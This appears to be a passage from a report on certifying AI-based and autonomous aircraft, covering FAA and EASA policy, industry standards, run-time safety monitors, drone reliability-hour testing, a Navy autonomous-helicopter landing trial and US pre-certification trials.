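US rules already require an aircraft designer to show that a system performs its intended function and that its failures are acceptably mitigated. In its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA expects these rules to be adequate for "learned" systems, which stop changing before they enter service. It leaves "learning" systems, which keep changing in flight, to further research.

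Showing compliance is difficult because an applicant cannot trace a network's weights back to written requirements. For now, the FAA and each applicant agree on the evidence for a particular project in a document called an issue paper. The agency encourages companies to start with functions whose failure would do little harm. Aviation engineers grade this potential harm with a design assurance level, from A for a function whose failure could be catastrophic to E for one whose failure would not affect safety. Level C is for a "major" failure, two steps below catastrophic.

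The FAA is also studying arguments based on three properties. Intent means that the developers specified the right behaviour, correctness means that the system delivers it, and innocuity means that nothing else in the system causes unacceptable harm. The FAA regards innocuity as the largest challenge for AI. Passing tests is weaker evidence of innocuity than of the other two properties, because tests usually check for behaviour that somebody thought to specify.

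The roadmap gave early 2026 as the date for papers setting out stable policy on particular uses of AI, but gave no date for the more general advisory circulars. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft aircraft-certification policy on 28 September 2026. Project-by-project negotiation is therefore probably still the main route to approval. The Air Current reports that the FAA postponed until mid-2026 its policy on target safety levels for winged electric aircraft that take off vertically.

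The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has made more progress on formal rules, but has not finished them either. EASA (2026) divides AI into levels by the human's role. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it makes decisions or acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. The agency proposed its first detailed specifications, covering Levels 1 and 2, in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. In September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency had not yet published its responses or a planned second proposal that would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

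An aircraft that flies without human supervision falls under Level 3, which EASA has so far addressed only in a draft concept paper. The draft, released in June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August, also covers reinforcement learning for the first time (EASA, 2026). EASA's advice to other authorities is more immediately useful to a test team. The agency suggests that authorities ask applicants what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, and whether the human's expected role is realistic when things go wrong.

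### Two standards for two kinds of evidence

Industry committees are writing the detailed method that the regulators lack. Since 2019, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have worked on a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It sets objectives for the training data, the learning process and the finished model. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a committee presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, reports that the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments and gives June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as still a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

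Even once the document is published, it will not cover many of the controllers in this field. The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed, and only functions up to level C. This excludes controllers trained by reinforcement learning and any network whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. EUROCAE plans a report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

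The AI systems closest to approval only give information to a pilot, who still flies the aircraft. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) describes a camera-based traffic detector from the Swiss company Daedalean, which was seeking level C approval from both the FAA and EASA. By June 2025 the company had completed two of four audits and expected certification by the end of that year. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites an EASA manager who thought an AI traffic detector might be certified early in 2026. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected a warning system for runway overruns to be certified first.

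ASTM F3269 takes another approach, run-time assurance, which lets the developer concentrate the assurance work on the monitor and the backup. ASTM International first published the standard in 2017 for uncrewed aircraft and extended it to aircraft more generally in the 2021 edition. It is a voluntary practice, and an applicant can rely on it only as far as the authority agrees. The FAA does not include it among the standards it expects to apply or extend for AI, and in its roadmap the agency treats run-time assurance for AI as a subject for research.

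### Does the learned part need its own assurance?

The Air Current describes an "intense debate" over how to assure learned algorithms. Bill Gray, the test pilot on the X-62A flights, could accept handing the jet to what he calls "completely unproven robots" because of the safety trips. Relying on a safety monitor is attractive for approval because retraining the network does not undo the work of verifying the monitor.

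Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* sets out the opposing view, that regulators must also assess the training data, the validation methods and the conditions in which a model becomes unreliable. A monitor can enforce only limits that someone can define and measure, such as bank angle. If a network overlooks a glider in a camera image, a monitor can catch the mistake only if it has another way to detect the glider, which would mean it was no longer a simple monitor.

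The FAA asks why a backup that can guarantee safe performance should not fly the aircraft all the time. There is often a reasonable answer. For example, a backup that always turns away from traffic may be perfectly safe but unable to deliver cargo. The FAA also asks whether the engineers designed the monitor's model correctly and how confident anyone can be in the backup. These questions are harder because answering them involves all the difficulties of testing a rare event.

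Evidence that the controller rarely needs intervention also lowers the reliability that the monitor must be shown to have. Suppose the target is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If the monitor has to intervene once every 100 hours, it may miss only one intervention in 10 million, but if it has to intervene once every 10,000 hours, it may miss one in 100,000. The second requirement is a hundred times less demanding, though still not easy to demonstrate.

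The monitor-first position therefore seems right for an experimental jet at high altitude, where the limits are clear and a safe recovery is nearly always possible. It is much less convincing for perception or for the last seconds before touchdown. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reports on a three-year project that considered run-time assurance among other methods, and it still recommends new standards specific to AI.

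### Small drones and the hours they must fly

For small drones, the FAA has a method that mostly avoids this argument. In durability and reliability testing, the maker must fly the finished drone for a required number of hours without a serious failure, but doesn't have to explain the software line by line. In 2022, the Matternet M2 delivery drone became the first to receive a type certificate this way.

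The FAA's criteria for the M2 defined a serious failure as a crash, a loss of control, a departure from the permitted area, or an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery zone. Once a drone had begun the tests, the maker had to report every flight it made, including any that went badly. The flights had to cover the extremes of weight, wind, temperature and distance, including the worst combinations, and could not require an exceptionally skilled pilot.

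The required hours rise with the risk to people below. A simplified calculation shows why. If *λ* is the crash rate per hour, *ρ* the number of people per square kilometre, *A* the area a falling drone hits, and *k* the chance that a person in that area is outdoors and dies, then

deaths per hour = *λ* × *ρ* × *A* × *k*.

Suppose *A* is 10 square metres, *k* is one in ten, and society accepts one death per million flight hours. These figures are invented and are not the FAA's thresholds. Combining them with the 3/*n* rule gives the following hours.

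| People per square kilometre | Highest acceptable crash rate | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (farmland) | 1 in 50 hours | 150 |
| 1,000 (suburb) | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 |
| 5,000 (city) | 1 in 5,000 hours | 15,000 |

Ten drones could complete the 3,000 flight hours needed for suburban operation by flying 300 hours each. A heavier or faster drone would need more hours because it endangers a larger area and is more likely to kill anyone it hits.

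Accident-free flight hours may include few equipment failures, so the maker also has to deliberately cause the likely ones. For the M2, these included failures of the propulsion, the radio link, GPS, the control station, and any flight-control part with no backup. The drone did not have to finish its delivery after a failure, but it had to stay under control and inside its flight area. These are constrained high-risk tests, which a maker can fly over empty ground.

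The method works for small drones because their targets, unlike an airliner's, are practical to verify by testing. It provides little evidence of how well a drone avoids other aircraft, since the drone may fly all 3,000 hours without meeting one. One of the FAA's goals for 2026 to 2030 is to concentrate its resources on complex and higher-risk operations, according to its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026).

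### A helicopter takes a pilot's test

Flight hours measure reliability, but an autonomous aircraft also has to make decisions that authorities now entrust to qualified pilots. One option is to give the software the same test as a pilot. Costello, Jewell and Xu, in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, tried this with 21 flights of a UH-1 helicopter in 2017 and 2018 for a US Navy research programme. Software built by Aurora Flight Sciences, where Jewell was a test pilot, scanned the ground with a laser, chose a landing spot and landed while a safety pilot watched.

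Navy and Marine Corps pilots assess unprepared landing sites with the SWEEP checklist (size/slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power). Costello and colleagues used the checklist to judge the software twice, first against the written requirements and then against a qualified pilot's opinion.

The first six flights were scripted. The test team placed boxes on the ground and drove a golf cart into the landing zone during approaches, and the software broke off the landings and flew its escape route as it should. To pass, the helicopter had to make 25 autonomous landings with no violations, and it made 33.

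The aircraft made the other 15 flights at a Marine Corps exercise in the Californian desert, where Marines chose the sites. It landed autonomously 46 times, once in a dust cloud that completely hid the ground. But its software treated small shrubs as obstacles, although a pilot would have expected the downwash to blow them aside. At a dirt runway, the software avoided the sandbags that Marines had laid out to mark the landing spot and chose somewhere else. On a flight carrying water, it could not find an acceptable spot, so the safety pilot landed manually.

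None of the software's decisions would have been unsafe. It kept at least 20 metres from obstacles, while the helicopter's rotor reaches only about 7.4 metres from its hub. With such a wide margin, the software refuses rather than risk a collision, which is sensible in a demonstration but can leave Marines without water. Senior naval officers who certify pilots reviewed the results and unanimously concluded that the system was not ready to make a pilot's decisions. Costello and colleagues judged it unsuitable for the mission.

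The column for aborted landings shows zero for every flight because it counts only takeovers made for safety reasons or because a requirement was violated. The safety pilot did take over for other reasons, either to reach a better spot or to land where the software would not. Someone who read only that column would get too favorable a view of the results and miss the main finding.

The test also left out two of the six items on the checklist. Elevation hardly mattered at these sites, and the helicopter always had a power reserve above 5 percent, so the test never included a site where the correct assessment was "too high and too heavy". One pilot flew every test, although a committee of flight-test experts reached the conclusions.

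Twenty-five landings without a failure support only an upper limit of about 11 percent on the failure rate. A short test can still be enough for a human pilot because the examiner can assume the pilot knows many things the test doesn't cover. A pilot who knows to avoid a box also knows that a tumbleweed will blow away and that sandbags in a neat pattern are probably a signal. Software that passes a test with boxes may still respond wrongly to tumbleweeds or sandbags.

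The FAA would object to the comparison. In its roadmap, it tells developers to treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human", and it avoids speaking of trust in AI because the designer is responsible. A commanding officer, however, qualifies a pilot largely on trust in that person's judgement. Under the FAA's approach, engineers would write a requirement about sandbags, and perhaps another when the next unit marked its site with a coloured panel. Costello and colleagues suggest using the SWEEP checklist as a boundary instead. The software could choose freely within all the limits, and would return to a known, fixed behaviour when it reached one. This would make refusals predictable but no less frequent.

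### Approval in stages across 26 states

The United States is now letting some new aircraft do useful work in trials before they are fully certified. Daleo (2026), in *DOT’s 26-State Electric and Autonomous Aircraft Trials Officially Begin*, reports that the FAA and the Department of Transportation expect the trials, which include electric air taxis and autonomous cargo drones, to last at least three years. In the first flights, Beta Technologies' electric Alia CX300 carried manufactured organs in Maryland and Virginia.

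Daleo calls the aircraft "precertified", meaning they are not yet certified. Normally, a commercial operator waits for the FAA to approve the aircraft type. In the trials, operators begin with limited missions such as cargo, then expand to more states and more complex operations, while the FAA uses the data to write future rules. The programme's goal is routine autonomous operations within three years. The Alia is designed to carry a pilot, so its organ deliveries provide more evidence about electric aircraft than about autonomous ones.

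Permission for one stage should not automatically count as evidence for the next. An autonomous cargo aircraft might have flown for a year over farmland with 50 people per square kilometre. Its record on battery life, radio equipment and handling should mostly apply in a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre. But by the drone calculation, the acceptable crash rate there is twenty times lower, and the aircraft will probably meet more traffic. The authority could approve the suburban route with a safety pilot on board at first, or only at certain hours, until the company has evidence from flights there.

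Even a large trial cannot demonstrate a very low accident rate. Forty aircraft flying 600 hours a year would log 72,000 hours in three years, and if none crashed, the upper limit on the crash rate would still be one per 24,000 hours. Trials are much better at measuring frequent events, such as lost radio links, pilot takeovers and encounters with other traffic. In the earlier landing example, the calculated risk depended on whether another aircraft crosses the approach once in 10,000 landings or once in 1,000. Thirty thousand landings in service would produce about three crossings in the first case and thirty in the second, enough to tell which assumption was wrong.
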